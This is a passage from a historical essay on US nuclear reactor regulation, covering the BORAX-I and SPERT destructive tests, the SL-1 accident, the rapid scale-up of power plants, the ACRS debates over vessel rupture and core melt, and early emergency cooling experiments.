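In practice Douglas seems to have been closer to the truth. Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), he quoted a 1971 law review article that called the conversion of power-plant permits into operating licences "automatic". This alone does not prove that money swayed the AEC, because a company that expected a refusal could change its plant until the staff were satisfied, which is how the system was supposed to work.

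The case that prompted his dissent is harder to dismiss. Columbia University wanted to operate a small research reactor on its Manhattan campus, for which it had received a construction permit in 1963. A licensing board refused because the AEC had never set accident standards for reactors of that type and the board did not want to invent its own. An appeal board overruled it, relying on safety tests that the reactor's manufacturer had run. Two of the appeal board's three members were AEC staff.

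Two nearly finished plants later ran into serious trouble. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio gave up on nuclear power there in January 1984, after the NRC had halted safety-related work because of poor quality control. That month a licensing board refused the Byron plant in Illinois an operating licence for similar reasons, though it relented in October after more hearings. Both plants had shoddy or poorly documented work, which inspectors can check against a standard. Fermi's critics doubted the design itself, which is a harder reason for a regulator to refuse a finished plant. Opponents of the Ravenswood plant in New York City and the Bodega Bay plant in California had an easier task in 1963 and 1964, because the companies had not yet built the reactors.

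### Unproven designs today

American regulators have since tried to settle more questions before construction. In 1989 the NRC issued Part 52 of its regulations, which allows it to approve a standard design in advance and to grant a single licence to build and operate a plant. According to the Federal Register (2007), the rule was meant to resolve safety and environmental issues early and to encourage standard plants. This makes it less likely that a plant will be built and never run, but it suits developers who already have a finished design. Others can still use the two-step route, as TerraPower did in 2024 for a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming.

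A design that differs greatly from older water-cooled reactors, or that relies on novel safety features, must also satisfy section 50.43(e) of the regulations. This applies to an operating licence but not to a construction permit, so a developer can still start building while the evidence is incomplete. The developer can comply in either of two ways:

- It can show by analysis, tests, experience or some combination that each safety feature works and that the features do not interfere with one another. It must also have enough data to check its calculation methods across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.
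- It can test a prototype plant across the same range of conditions. The eCFR, the official online edition of the regulations, defines this as a plant similar to the planned one in all features and size, possibly with extra protection during the tests.

Analysis alone may be enough for a particular feature, but the developer still needs measurements to show that the analysis can be trusted. Brooks would probably have found the feature-by-feature route inadequate, because it tests only what the designers already know to be important. The prototype route is closer to what he wanted, but someone has to build and run a whole plant first.

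The newer *10 CFR Part 53* is meant to cover any type of reactor. It sets safety criteria for design-basis accidents, which a plant must be built to withstand, and separate criteria for the other events that regulators consider in a licence review.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed executive orders to speed up approvals. One required the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to finish revising its regulations by November 2026. Another directed the Department of Energy to use its own authority to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories, and to aim to start them by 4 July 2026. The department also promotes nuclear power, so for these reactors the order recombined promotion and regulation, which Congress had separated when it broke up the AEC.

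The NRC also had to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military had already tested, and it was not to review again the risks they had dealt with. A completed test is better evidence than a promise to test later, but its value depends on how closely the test reactor matches the commercial plant. A test reactor without Fermi's zirconium pieces, for example, would not have shown that one could come loose.

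## Reactors destroyed on purpose

A prototype can reveal unforeseen faults, but its owners will not wreck it to see what an accident would do. Starting in 1953, engineers at the National Reactor Testing Station, the AEC's desert site in Idaho, deliberately let small reactors run out of control, and eventually pushed some until they blew up.

### Steam as a brake

BORAX-I, the first of these reactors, was built to test whether boiling would shut a reactor down. Early water-cooled reactors kept their water under pressure to keep it from boiling, because most engineers expected bubbles in the core to make the chain reaction erratic. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory thought bubbles would stop it. According to *Imagining the Worst*, a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's official history, he got the idea from an accidental withdrawal of a control rod at a small reactor in Chicago.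 Steam pushes water out of the core, so fewer neutrons slow down and fewer split uranium. If he was right, a reactor that grew too hot would shut itself down even if its operators and machinery failed. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, backed the experiment.

BORAX-I had more than 500 thin fuel plates of uranium-aluminium alloy covered in pure aluminium. They stood in an open tank of water 4 feet across and about 13 feet deep, with earth piled around it. Four of the reactor's five control rods worked in the usual way, but springs could shoot the central one out of the core in less than a quarter of a second. The operators sat in a trailer half a mile away, and nobody was allowed closer while the reactor ran.

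Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* describes how the Argonne team deliberately caused an accident. Reactivity is the percentage by which each generation of neutrons outnumbers the last, and a rod is worth 2 per cent if pulling it out adds that much. The operators pushed in the central rod until it was worth the reactivity they wanted to test, withdrew the other rods until the chain reaction just sustained itself at about one watt, and released the springs that drove the central rod out. They then left the other rods out for 1 to 20 seconds to see what the reactor would do unaided. AI developers now test some models in a similar way, with their safeguards switched off.

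In 1953 the team increased the reactivity a little at a time, using earlier results to judge whether the next step would be safe. With the water at boiling point, they raised it to about 2.1 per cent. That run threw water 30 feet into the air and bent the fuel plates so badly that the control rods jammed, but the plates did not melt. The team straightened the plates, found that even mild runs now bent them again, and stopped this kind of test for the year. Only a few of the 1953 runs had used cold water, which is a harder test because the plates must give the water more heat before steam can form.

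### The last run of BORAX-I

By 1954 Argonne was preparing a larger reactor to replace BORAX-I. It proposed more cold-water runs on BORAX-I, then a final run violent enough to start melting the fuel. The AEC's reactor development staff and the ACRS agreed that this was worthwhile. Zinn told the AEC that at worst the site would be unusable for some weeks while his people decontaminated it.

For the final run, the team fitted a stronger central rod and calibrated it at about 4 per cent. The formula from the 1955 Geneva paper, τ = τ₀ / k, shows how quickly the power would rise. In BORAX-I a generation of neutrons took about 0.000065 seconds. Dietrich estimated that the reactor began shutting itself down when the rod had added only about 3.3 of its 4 per cent. Subtracting the 0.7 per cent or so that depends on delayed neutrons leaves a k of about 0.025, so

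τ = 0.000065 / 0.025 = 0.0026 seconds

This interval, 2.6 milliseconds, is called the reactor's period. With this period, the power doubled every 1.8 milliseconds. It rose about a thousandfold in ten doublings, or 18 milliseconds, and a billionfold in thirty, or 54 milliseconds.

Wind delayed the test on 21 July, and the invited guests went home. The next morning a light wind was blowing towards empty desert, and the operators released the rod at 8:20. A column of dark smoke rose about 80 feet. Zinn shouted to Harold Lichtenberger, the physicist at the controls, to put the rods back in, and Lichtenberger replied that one of them was in the air.

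The explosion broke the steel tank into pieces, threw the 2,200-pound control rod machinery about 30 feet into the air, and scattered bits of fuel for 200 to 300 feet. The tank was designed for a pressure of 125 pounds per square inch. An Argonne engineer worked out from a dent in a pressure gauge that the pressure had reached at least 6,000 and probably more than 10,000.

Radiation at the trailer jumped to more than 400 milliroentgens an hour but fell below 1 within five minutes. A rough survey of the debris found no sign that a large share of the fission products had left the area. This was good news for Idaho, but it provided little evidence about power stations because the burst made very few fission products. It released only as much energy as the 500-megawatt reactor in WASH-740 would produce in about a quarter of a second.

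### Why the forecast was too low

The team had expected the burst to release about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4 per cent of the fuel plates, in the middle of the core. It released about 135 megawatt-seconds and melted most of the core. The period was slightly longer than the 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds they had forecast, which should have made the burst milder.

The forecast of energy was off by less than a factor of two, but the forecast of melting was off by more than a factor of ten. The melting error was larger because melting has a threshold, and many plates that would have stayed just below it at 80 megawatt-seconds went well past it at 135.

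Dietrich blamed the faulty forecast on extrapolation from what he called "very meager" data from the cold-water runs of 1953. The 1954 runs supplied more data, and when he plotted the energies of all the cold-water runs together, the destructive one fell roughly in line with the rest. The trend in peak power also pointed to about 14 billion watts, within the measured range of 13 to 20 billion. These results support his explanation because they suggest that the chain reaction followed the same pattern as in the milder runs. But he drew the trend line when he already knew the result of the destructive run. He also subtracted 4 megawatt-seconds from each run's energy to allow for heating the plates to boiling point, a figure he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

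He also gave a physical reason why mild runs could mislead. When the power rises slowly, heat has time to spread through a fuel plate, so the centre is only a few per cent hotter than the surface. With a period of 2.6 milliseconds, the centre heats up more than twice as much as the surface. Only the surface can boil the water, so the inside of the plate gets much hotter before steam slows the reaction.

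There was no trend to extrapolate to the explosion itself. Dietrich could not say whether steam alone had burst the tank or molten aluminium had also reacted with the water and added chemical energy. His evidence did not rule out steam alone, but nobody had ever heated so much metal so fast in cold water.

The team had moved in small steps until the last run, which cut the period from about 13 milliseconds, the shortest in the earlier cold-water runs, to 2.6 milliseconds. Argonne skipped the periods in between because bent plates would have made the reactor hard to use again, but skipping them sacrificed the main advantage of working in steps.

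The milder runs changed engineers' views on boiling, and Zinn concluded that boiling-water reactors were worth developing commercially. In July 1955 a successor, BORAX-III, briefly supplied the town of Arco, Idaho, with electricity.

### SPERT takes smaller steps

The AEC wanted universities to have reactors and needed to know how much reactivity it could safely let students control. It asked Phillips Petroleum, a contractor in Idaho, to find out. The company's programme, the Special Power Excursion Reactor Test (SPERT), started its first reactor in June 1955. Idaho National Laboratory says the engineers expected from the start to test reactors to destruction, and that they sent their results to the AEC and the ACRS to help set licensing requirements.

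The SPERT I program spent seven years on milder tests before its destructive ones. In June 1962, Spano and Miller's *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report* called the information from the last BORAX-I run "largely qualitative" because it came from a single test with limited instruments. Spano and Miller planned to test the range that Argonne had skipped, shortening the reactor period (the time power takes to grow by a factor of e) with each run and replacing damaged fuel as they went.

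The core had 270 aluminium-clad plates and sat in a pool of cold water. Miller, Sola and McCardell (1964), in *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program*, describe the damage as the runs became more violent:

| Period | What happened to the fuel |
|---|---|
| 7 milliseconds | The first plates warped permanently |
| 5 milliseconds | About 0.5 per cent of the plate area melted |
| 4.6 milliseconds | About 2 per cent melted, and nearly 80 per cent of the plates were too warped to use again |
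| 3.2 milliseconds | An explosion destroyed the core |

In the runs up to the one with a 4.6-millisecond period, the pressures in the water rose in line with the trend and stayed low, at about 9 pounds per square inch. Melting some of the fuel had not caused an explosion, and nothing suggested that melting more would. For the next run, on 5 November 1962, the team chose a period that would melt about 40 per cent of the core. They forecast a peak power of 2.3 billion watts and an energy release of 33 megawatt-seconds.

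The reactor reached 2.3 billion watts, released 31 megawatt-seconds of energy and shut itself down as expected. About 15 milliseconds after the peak, the chain reaction had almost died away and the fuel was already cooling. The pressure near the core then rose from almost nothing to about 2,800 pounds per square inch in less than a third of a millisecond. The explosion wrecked the core, bulged the steel vessel and sent water 80 feet into the air. By then, about 8 per cent of the core had melted completely and about 35 per cent in part.

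Miller and colleagues thought a steam explosion was the most likely cause. As the plates heated, they buckled by more than the width of the gaps between them and trapped pockets of water. Molten fuel came out through cracks and superheated the trapped water, which flashed into steam. The steam threw hot fragments into the rest of the pool, making more steam. Chemical tests on the debris suggested that aluminium had reacted with water and released about 4 megawatt-seconds. But laboratory experiments had found this reaction too slow to start such an explosion unless something had already broken the metal into fine pieces.

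The SPERT run therefore largely answered Dietrich's question about steam and chemistry. It also showed that his explanation for the poor forecast was incomplete. With more data and smaller steps, the SPERT team predicted the energy to within about 6 per cent, but they could not predict the explosion, because it came from a process that had not occurred in any milder run. An extra run at 4 milliseconds might have revealed that process sooner, but the team still could not have known beforehand where the threshold lay.

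Nobody was hurt, because the safety plan relied on distance and pessimistic calculations, as the hazard summary reports did, and not on the forecast. Spano and Miller had calculated the radiation from a much larger burst, of 200 megawatt-seconds, using pessimistic assumptions about the weather and the release. The team ran the test from half a mile away, after waiting about two weeks for the right wind and searching the area from an airplane. They knew that an explosion like BORAX-I's might happen, even though they had seen no sign of one in their data.

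Miller and colleagues estimated that only 0.7 per cent of the fission products reached the air, nearly all of it noble gases. They found no radioactive iodine and calculated that less than 0.01 per cent of the iodine could have escaped undetected. DiNunno and colleagues had assumed that half the iodine would leave the core of a power reactor. The SPERT result is not a fair test of whether that figure was too pessimistic, because the SPERT fuel was hot for a very short time and was under several feet of cold water. A power reactor that has lost its water could have molten fuel for hours.

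### SL-1

The only fatal excursion at an American power reactor came between the two tests. SL-1 was a small Army reactor in Idaho, a prototype for plants that would supply heat and electricity to remote bases. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting its control rods after a shutdown, which required lifting the central rod a few inches by hand. One of them lifted it much further, for reasons nobody has established. The power surged, and all three men died.

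General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) puts the energy at about 130 megawatt-seconds, almost the same as BORAX-I's, and the period at about 4 milliseconds. Dietrich's report had already shown that a small, cold, plate-fuelled reactor could destroy itself if a powerful rod came out quickly, and Argonne, which had run BORAX-I, had also designed SL-1. The design nevertheless let a single rod start the reactor, and the maintenance procedure had people stand on top of the reactor while they moved that rod by hand.

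The earlier tests were a poorer guide to how SL-1 would shut itself down. By General Electric's figures, a given volume of steam reduced reactivity in SL-1 only about a sixth as much as in an early SPERT core. Stopping the surge would have taken about 14 litres of steam, spread over a third of the plate surface, and that much could not form in time. The centres of the hottest plates reached about 2,000°C and began to vaporise. The plates burst and drove water out of the core, which probably ended the chain reaction. General Electric thought that ordinary steam had stopped the rise in power in BORAX-I before any plates vaporised.

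A self-limiting reactor can still kill the people next to it, as SL-1 did. Its chain reaction stopped without help, but only by wrecking the core. General Electric used the BORAX and SPERT measurements to build a mathematical model of excursions and found some justification for keeping a reactor's water close to boiling, so that steam would form sooner.

Because the tests used open tanks, they had also missed one of the worst effects. SL-1 had a closed vessel that was not quite full. Steam slammed the water above the core into the lid, and the blow lifted the vessel about nine feet. The tests also did not address how an excursion might start. BORAX-I used springs and a remote release, and experiments of that kind could not show how likely a tired or careless person was to pull a rod too far. American designers later adopted the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most effective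 rod all the way out, which protects against the mistake even if no one knows how often people make it.

### Reactors for space

Engineers also destroyed small reactors of a type designed to power satellites, to learn what would happen if a launch failed. In April 1964, the SNAPTRAN team in Idaho surrounded one with water, as would happen if it fell into the sea. Water slows neutrons and reflects them back into the core, so the power surged and the reactor blew apart at once. That was better than if it had kept running under water and built up fission products. Engineers destroyed a second reactor in the open air in January 1966.

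For the KIWI-TNT test, held in Nevada on 12 January 1965, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory altered the controls of a graphite reactor built for its nuclear rocket programme so that they could add reactivity far faster than normal. The burst released roughly 10,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, more than 70 times as much as BORAX-I, and vaporised part of the core.

The results of these tests were easier to apply than those of BORAX-I because the test reactor closely resembled the one meant to fly. The AEC launched its first reactor into orbit in April 1965, a year after the SNAPTRAN test in water. Nobody could test a full-sized power station this way, but a satellite reactor was small and cheap enough to destroy, and it contained few fission products because it had hardly run before launch.

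### What the tests left out

The excursion programme was most successful at answering its original question. Many university reactors used aluminium-clad plates in a pool of water, much like the SPERT core, and the tests showed how large a power surge such a reactor could stop unaided and roughly where this protection would fail.

Power stations differed from the test reactors in most important respects. Their fuel was usually uranium oxide in long metal tubes, and the oxide has a much higher melting point than aluminium. It also slows a power surge sooner than steam does, because most of it is uranium-238, which absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. Phillips later tested oxide fuel at SPERT, which provided some of the missing evidence. But the test cores were still small compared with a power station's, and a surge can develop differently in a large core.

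The more serious gap in these tests was loss of coolant. When the water is lost, the brake Untermyer discovered stops the chain reaction almost immediately, but the fission products keep producing heat. BORAX-I and SPERT-I had run too little to build up many fission products. They also had no high-pressure pipes to break and no emergency pumps to test.

During the 1960s, the ACRS complained that the AEC's safety research concentrated on excursions and neglected loss of coolant in large plants. The committee was by then reviewing reactors many times the size of Shippingport. The AEC planned loss-of-coolant experiments at the Semiscale and LOFT facilities in Idaho, but the ACRS had to advise on the large plants before it had the results.

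## Building larger reactors than anyone had operated

The ACRS was reviewing these large plants because utilities had begun ordering reactors several times the size of any in service. The table compares some of them with the largest American plant of the same type running at the time.

| Plant | Ordered | Electrical output (megawatts) | Largest comparable plant then running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden I, Illinois | 1956 | 180 | None, only experimental reactors |
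| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 1963 | 515 | Dresden I, 180 |
| Dresden II, Illinois | 1965 | 715 | Dresden I, 180 |
| Indian Point II, New York | By 1966 | 916 | Indian Point I, about a third of the size |
| Browns Ferry, Alabama (two reactors) | 1966 | 1,065 each | Dresden I, 180 |

Each Browns Ferry reactor was to be almost six times as powerful as Dresden I. Oyster Creek, intermediate in size, could have provided some experience, but it did not enter commercial service until December 1969. By then, Walker reports, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 plants larger than Oyster Creek, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

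### Why the orders came so quickly

A nuclear plant cost more to build than a coal plant but less to fuel. Its owner had to run it almost constantly to recover the construction cost. Building a large plant also helped, because it needs only one site, one control room and one set of foundations. Manufacturers estimated the cost of big reactors by extrapolating from small ones. Nuclear electricity could compete with coal on those estimates, so its commercial case depended on reactors of a size that nobody had operated.

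General Electric set off the boom in 1963 by offering to build all of Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to win over other buyers. Westinghouse, its main rival, made similar offers. Over the next three years the two companies sold 12 of these "turnkey" plants and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. The buyer of a turnkey plant was supposed to have only to switch it on. Philip Sporn, a former head of a large power company, warned Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that General Electric had based its price on extrapolation rather than experience.

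The offers persuaded several utilities anyway. In 1966 even the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency in coal country, chose reactors for Browns Ferry. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of all generating capacity ordered.

Manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, apparently with success, and they allowed large margins for error. But by the late 1960s, the biggest coal units were disappointing their owners. One utility executive had hoped they would run like the old ones, but said, "They sure as hell don't." By then utilities had dozens of large reactors on order.

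### How size changed the hazard

A larger reactor gives off more heat after shutdown. By the formula in the 1955 Geneva paper, a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, still gives off about 33 megawatts of heat nearly three hours after shutdown and more than 20 after a day. Both figures are 12 times those for the paper's 250-megawatt example. Melted fuel produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a larger mass is also harder to cool.

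Manufacturers did not enlarge containment buildings in proportion to reactor power. A containment building limits pressure partly by giving steam and gas room to expand, and the new buildings had less room per megawatt.

The largest plants also needed thicker pressure vessels, with walls of ten to fourteen inches, where earlier walls had usually been three to ten. Engineers were unsure how the extra thickness or years of radiation would affect the steel.

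Utilities were meanwhile asking to build closer to cities, arguing that safety equipment could make up for the shorter distance. Herbert Kouts, who chaired the ACRS in 1964, told the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, that equipment used in place of distance had to be "extraordinarily reliable".

### The letter about pressure vessels

If a reactor's pressure vessel burst, the cooling water would escape, and the break might also wreck the equipment meant to replace that water. In 1963, when the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for building reactor vessels, experts did not consider such a burst a credible possibility, so designers provided no protection against it.

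C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the ACRS, questioned this confidence in April 1965. Pressure vessels in other industries had a good safety record going back 50 years, but he thought this was partly because their owners inspected them regularly and repaired the flaws. Nobody had been doing this for reactor vessels, and research on how radiation weakens metal had only recently begun.

David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne and a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), raised the problem of a break in the reactor vessel when Commonwealth Edison applied to build Dresden II. A General Electric representative told him that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. The committee's members disagreed about whether a complete break was possible. They approved Dresden II because it was far from any large city, but they didn't want other companies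 to cite it as a precedent for sites with more people nearby.

On 24 November 1965 the committee's chairman, W. D. Manly, wrote to Seaborg that the probability of a disastrous rupture was "very low", but he asked for better inspection of vessels in the factory and in service. For reactors near cities, he also wanted designs that would keep the core cool and stop flying pieces of steel from piercing the containment if a vessel did break.

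The AEC published the letter with its own statement promising more research, something it had never done with an ACRS letter before. People in the industry were openly hostile. One complained that the committee's members "should have to prove the justification of their question", and another asked where such speculation would stop. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, believed that the possibility of a massive failure "has been reduced to zero".

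The critics' worry was reasonable, because a committee can always imagine another accident and a regulator has to stop somewhere. But Babcock and Wilcox could not have established a probability of zero from the few large vessels then in service. Much of what the ACRS wanted was also modest. It asked for the kind of inspections that McCullough credited for the good record of ordinary vessels, and it did not ask the AEC to stop licensing.

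In response to the request for inspection, the AEC's staff told applicants to design vessels that inspectors could examine for cracks, and in 1967 they issued criteria stricter than the engineers' code. The industry objected again, but the engineers' society later adopted several of the changes. By July 1968 the ACRS was satisfied that manufacturers were building and inspecting vessels much better, which made a rupture less likely. It saw less progress on designs that could survive a rupture, and containments still could not withstand one.

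### A molten core and the containment

In the summer of 1966 the ACRS reviewed Indian Point II and a third reactor at Dresden. Dresden III was to be a copy of Dresden II, and one member, Theos Thompson, expected the committee to have "a very easy time". Then members asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer.

They had in mind an accident that began like the maximum credible one, with a broken pipe and a failure of the emergency core cooling system (the pumps, tanks and pipes meant to refill the reactor). The melted fuel would then collect at the bottom of the steel vessel, melt through it and the containment's concrete floor, and sink into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", after the direction the fuel would travel. On the way down, the fuel might also set off a steam or chemical explosion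 strong enough to break open the containment building.

Until then, regulators had assumed that the containment would hold even if the fuel melted, and experts were confident that it would in smaller reactors. In a large reactor, however, the melted fuel might itself destroy the containment building, on which the 1962 siting calculation depended.

Neither manufacturer knew how to contain a large molten core. General Electric added a core-flooding system to both Dresden II and Dresden III. Westinghouse proposed two such systems for Indian Point II, along with a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel, but did not claim the catcher was proven to work.

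The ACRS approved both plants with the extra cooling and drafted a strongly worded letter to accompany the approval. Its members wanted more reliable emergency cooling and reactors that could withstand a melted core if that cooling failed. They hoped this work would be well advanced within two years.

On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. Seaborg feared it would harm the industry, and Indian Point II already had some public opponents. He offered to set up a task force to study the problem. Some committee members protested that they had approved the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to wait. The AEC had treated the committee's Fermi report in much the same way ten years earlier.

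### The Ergen report

William Ergen of Oak Ridge led the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. The AEC wanted a report in about two months but did not publish one until October 1967. Ergen told the ACRS early on that the group's membership might make its conclusions too optimistic. He and a minority of members considered dissenting because many of the conclusions rested on judgement rather than solid fact. They dropped the idea when their colleagues agreed to revise the text.

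Even so, the task force conceded that if the coolant escaped and the emergency cooling failed, knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that existing containments would hold. Molten fuel might get through in a few hours to a few days. According to Walker, no official body had publicly admitted before that a loss of coolant could lead to a breach of the containment.

The task force nevertheless thought that regulators could rely on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. It recommended more research on cooling and higher standards for the pipes, pumps and valves that carried the coolant. It suggested only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on the designs the ACRS had asked for, which might contain a melted core.

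The AEC's staff thought this was too optimistic and told the ACRS that existing tests of emergency cooling did not adequately support it. They also worried that pouring cold water into a hot vessel might crack its thick walls and let the new water drain out. The ACRS was disappointed that the task force had offered so little on new designs. The AEC announced the report in a press release that left out its findings, and withdrew the report's document number, which made copies harder to find.

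### Preventing the accident instead

After 1966, regulators concentrated on keeping the core from melting. The containment was still useful in smaller accidents, but regulators could no longer count on it to hold in every accident.

The AEC kept issuing construction permits for plants with emergency cooling comparable to that of Dresden III or Indian Point II. Owners of plants under construction agreed to add cooling capacity. Some plants already in operation had "virtually no" emergency cooling, and the staff told their owners to make studying the problem a top priority. James Young of General Electric suggested that the AEC might relax some requirements for limiting the effects of accidents in return. Clifford Beck of the AEC's staff refused, saying that plants needed both kinds of protection until a major accident was unlikely enough for regulators to ignore.

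Preventing accidents also depended on builders following the drawings. In September 1967, workers testing the pressure vessel at Oyster Creek found a leak. Inspectors eventually found cracks in 123 of the 137 short steel tubes that held the control rod housings, and bad welds on all 137. Workers had to crawl through a pipe 26 inches wide and climb a 30-foot rope ladder to reach the tubes without moving the core's supports. The defects were unlikely to have caused a serious accident, and the vessel's walls had no cracks. But a proper inspection of the welds should have caught the defects much earlier.

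Inspectors later found misaligned parts and missing welds at Oyster Creek. In 1969 a pipe manufacturer told the AEC that the plant contained substandard pipes and some second-hand valves sold as new. The AEC confirmed much of this and made General Electric test or replace the suspect parts. The owners had hoped to start the plant in April 1968, but the AEC withheld permission for full power until August 1969. These problems led the AEC to draft its first quality assurance regulations for all nuclear plants. Early in 1967 the AEC's inspection division had employed only 26 reactor specialists.

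### The General Design Criteria

The AEC was also writing down what a safe design had to achieve. Until then its staff had judged each application separately, and a review panel complained in 1965 that companies had too little guidance. The staff published 27 draft criteria that November. They expanded the list to 70 in 1967, largely because of the new concerns about vessels and melting cores, and issued a final set of 55 in February 1971. These General Design Criteria set broad requirements and left the engineering to the applicant. For example, a plant had to withstand the worst earthquakes and floods expected at its site, and it needed two separate power lines from outside in case its own supply failed.

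Stephen Hanauer, a member of the ACRS, called the drafts "pious platitudes" that would do no great harm. The drafting history partly supports him. The ACRS had wanted a criterion requiring the containment to prevent a large release of radioactivity even if the emergency cooling failed. No existing design could meet it, so the drafters made the wording vaguer.

The single-failure rule in the criteria was more demanding. A designer has to show that the safety system still works if any one of its components fails during an accident. For example, if a pipe breaks, the outside power lines go dead and one of two emergency generators does not start, the pumps connected to the other generator must be able to cool the core on their own. In practice, a plant therefore needs at least two of most safety components. The rule suits a new technology because designers can apply it without knowing how often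 components fail.

Its weakness is that spare equipment may not fail independently. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 times they are needed. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a flood or a maintenance error disables both once in 1,000 times, that shared cause accounts for most of the danger, and a third pump exposed to it hardly helps. When the AEC's staff issued the criteria, they listed failures that disable redundant systems among the matters they had not yet worked out well enough to include.

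### A limit on size

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) stopped the growth in reactor size on 5 March 1973, when it announced that it would no longer accept applications for reactors producing more than 3,800 megawatts of heat, or about 1,300 megawatts of electricity. *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), its guide for applicants, explained that constant increases in size had required so many design changes that reviews were taking up a great deal of staff time. The AEC wanted to standardise plants and to gain experience with large ones before anyone built larger ones.

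A revised U.S. government guide that December kept the limit until at least January 1979 and extended it to all reactor types. The AEC promised to examine the operating history of large plants carefully before raising the limit. The first plants of about 1,100 megawatts were just starting up, so even reactors at the limit were larger than any with a useful operating record.

### Caution in the reviews, haste in the permits

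There is a good case that the AEC regulated cautiously. The ACRS identified vessel rupture and melt-through by reasoning, before either had happened at a power station. The AEC strengthened emergency cooling as a result and kept large reactors out of city centres. Beck acknowledged that the AEC had never been able to answer every safety question, but said it compensated by assuming worse conditions than it expected. If a finished plant still looked doubtful, the AEC could order it to run at reduced power.

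However, pessimistic assumptions protect the public only if they cover the worst that can happen, and after 1966 regulators knew that their assumptions might not do so. They had assumed that the containment would hold, and they now depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested in a real accident. Edson Case, who led the AEC's work on reactor standards, said in 1967 that the "real question" was how much confidence anyone could place in extrapolations to the larger plants.

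The AEC already made each plant raise its power in steps, but it did not apply the same principle to the industry as a whole. A utility could start building a 1,000-megawatt plant before anyone had run a 500-megawatt one. A temporary limit in 1966 would have slowed the industry and probably lost it orders to coal, and the ACRS never asked for a halt. But the limit of 1973 shows that the AEC could have imposed one. The AEC was fairly conservative in reviewing individual plants, but not in continuing to issue permits. By the time it decided to wait for operating experience, utilities were already building dozens of plants designed without that experience.

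## Emergency cooling: fixed limits in place of full-scale tests

According to the NRC's history of the period, Raymond Fraley, the executive secretary of the ACRS, hoped in March 1967 that the new plants' safety systems had considerable margin, "but this has yet to be proven". The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in LOFT (short for loss-of-fluid test), its experimental reactor in Idaho. LOFT's first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978, when about 70 power reactors were already running in the United States. In the meantime, the AEC relied on calculations and set fixed limits that the results had to meet.

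### The first few minutes

Suppose the largest pipe carrying water into a pressurised-water reactor breaks completely, and water pours from both ends. Before the break, the water is close to 600°F and at about 2,250 pounds per square inch. Within about a tenth of a second, the pressure falls far enough for the hottest water to boil. Steam replaces the liquid in the core, and the chain reaction stops before the control rods go in.

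The fuel still holds a lot of heat. The centre of a fuel pellet can be above 3,000°F while the cladding around it is at about 650°F. Once the water stops carrying heat away, the two temperatures even out, and the cladding can heat up by several hundred degrees in a few seconds.

After 10 or 15 seconds, the pressure drops below that of the accumulators, which are tanks of water under compressed gas. They empty into the reactor without pumps or electricity. Their water has to run down a gap between the vessel wall and the core, but steam is still rushing up the gap and can sweep the water out through the break, a problem engineers call bypass.

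The violent loss of coolant, known as blowdown, ends after 20 or 30 seconds. For perhaps another 10 seconds, water refills the bottom of the vessel while the core above it is nearly dry and decay heat warms the fuel. Pumps powered by emergency generators then push the water up through the core at around an inch a second. The steam this produces must escape through the pipes, and its resistance slows the rising water, so the upper part of a 12-foot core can stay hot for several minutes.

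The zirconium cladding has to survive all this. Hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, releases hydrogen that can burn or explode, and leaves the metal brittle. If brittle cladding shatters when cold water hits it, the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through.

### Water that missed the core

Phillips Petroleum, the contractor that ran SPERT, began small experiments in 1965 to prepare for LOFT. Its "semiscale" rig was a crude model of a pressurised-water reactor, with an electrically heated core. In November and December 1970 a successor company, Idaho Nuclear, ran four emergency cooling tests on the rig. The researchers heated the core, let the water escape, and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water went out through the break without reaching the core. The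 company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

The AEC replied, with good reason, that the rig was a poor model of a power station. The rig's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. A power station has two to four loops of pipe carrying water to and from the core, so if one breaks, emergency water can still arrive through the others. The rig had only one loop, which contained the break.

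But the researchers already knew all this when they made their predictions, and the result still surprised them. Engineers therefore learned little from the tests about whether cooling would fail in a power station, but they did learn that the methods used to predict cooling were unreliable. One scientist who worked on the tests felt fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core, but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

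In early 1971, Oak Ridge found that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers had claimed it would not fail below 2,700°F. Hot cladding also swelled by over 100 per cent in some cases, whereas the industry's tests had suggested a maximum of 60 per cent, and swollen rods could block the flow of cooling water.

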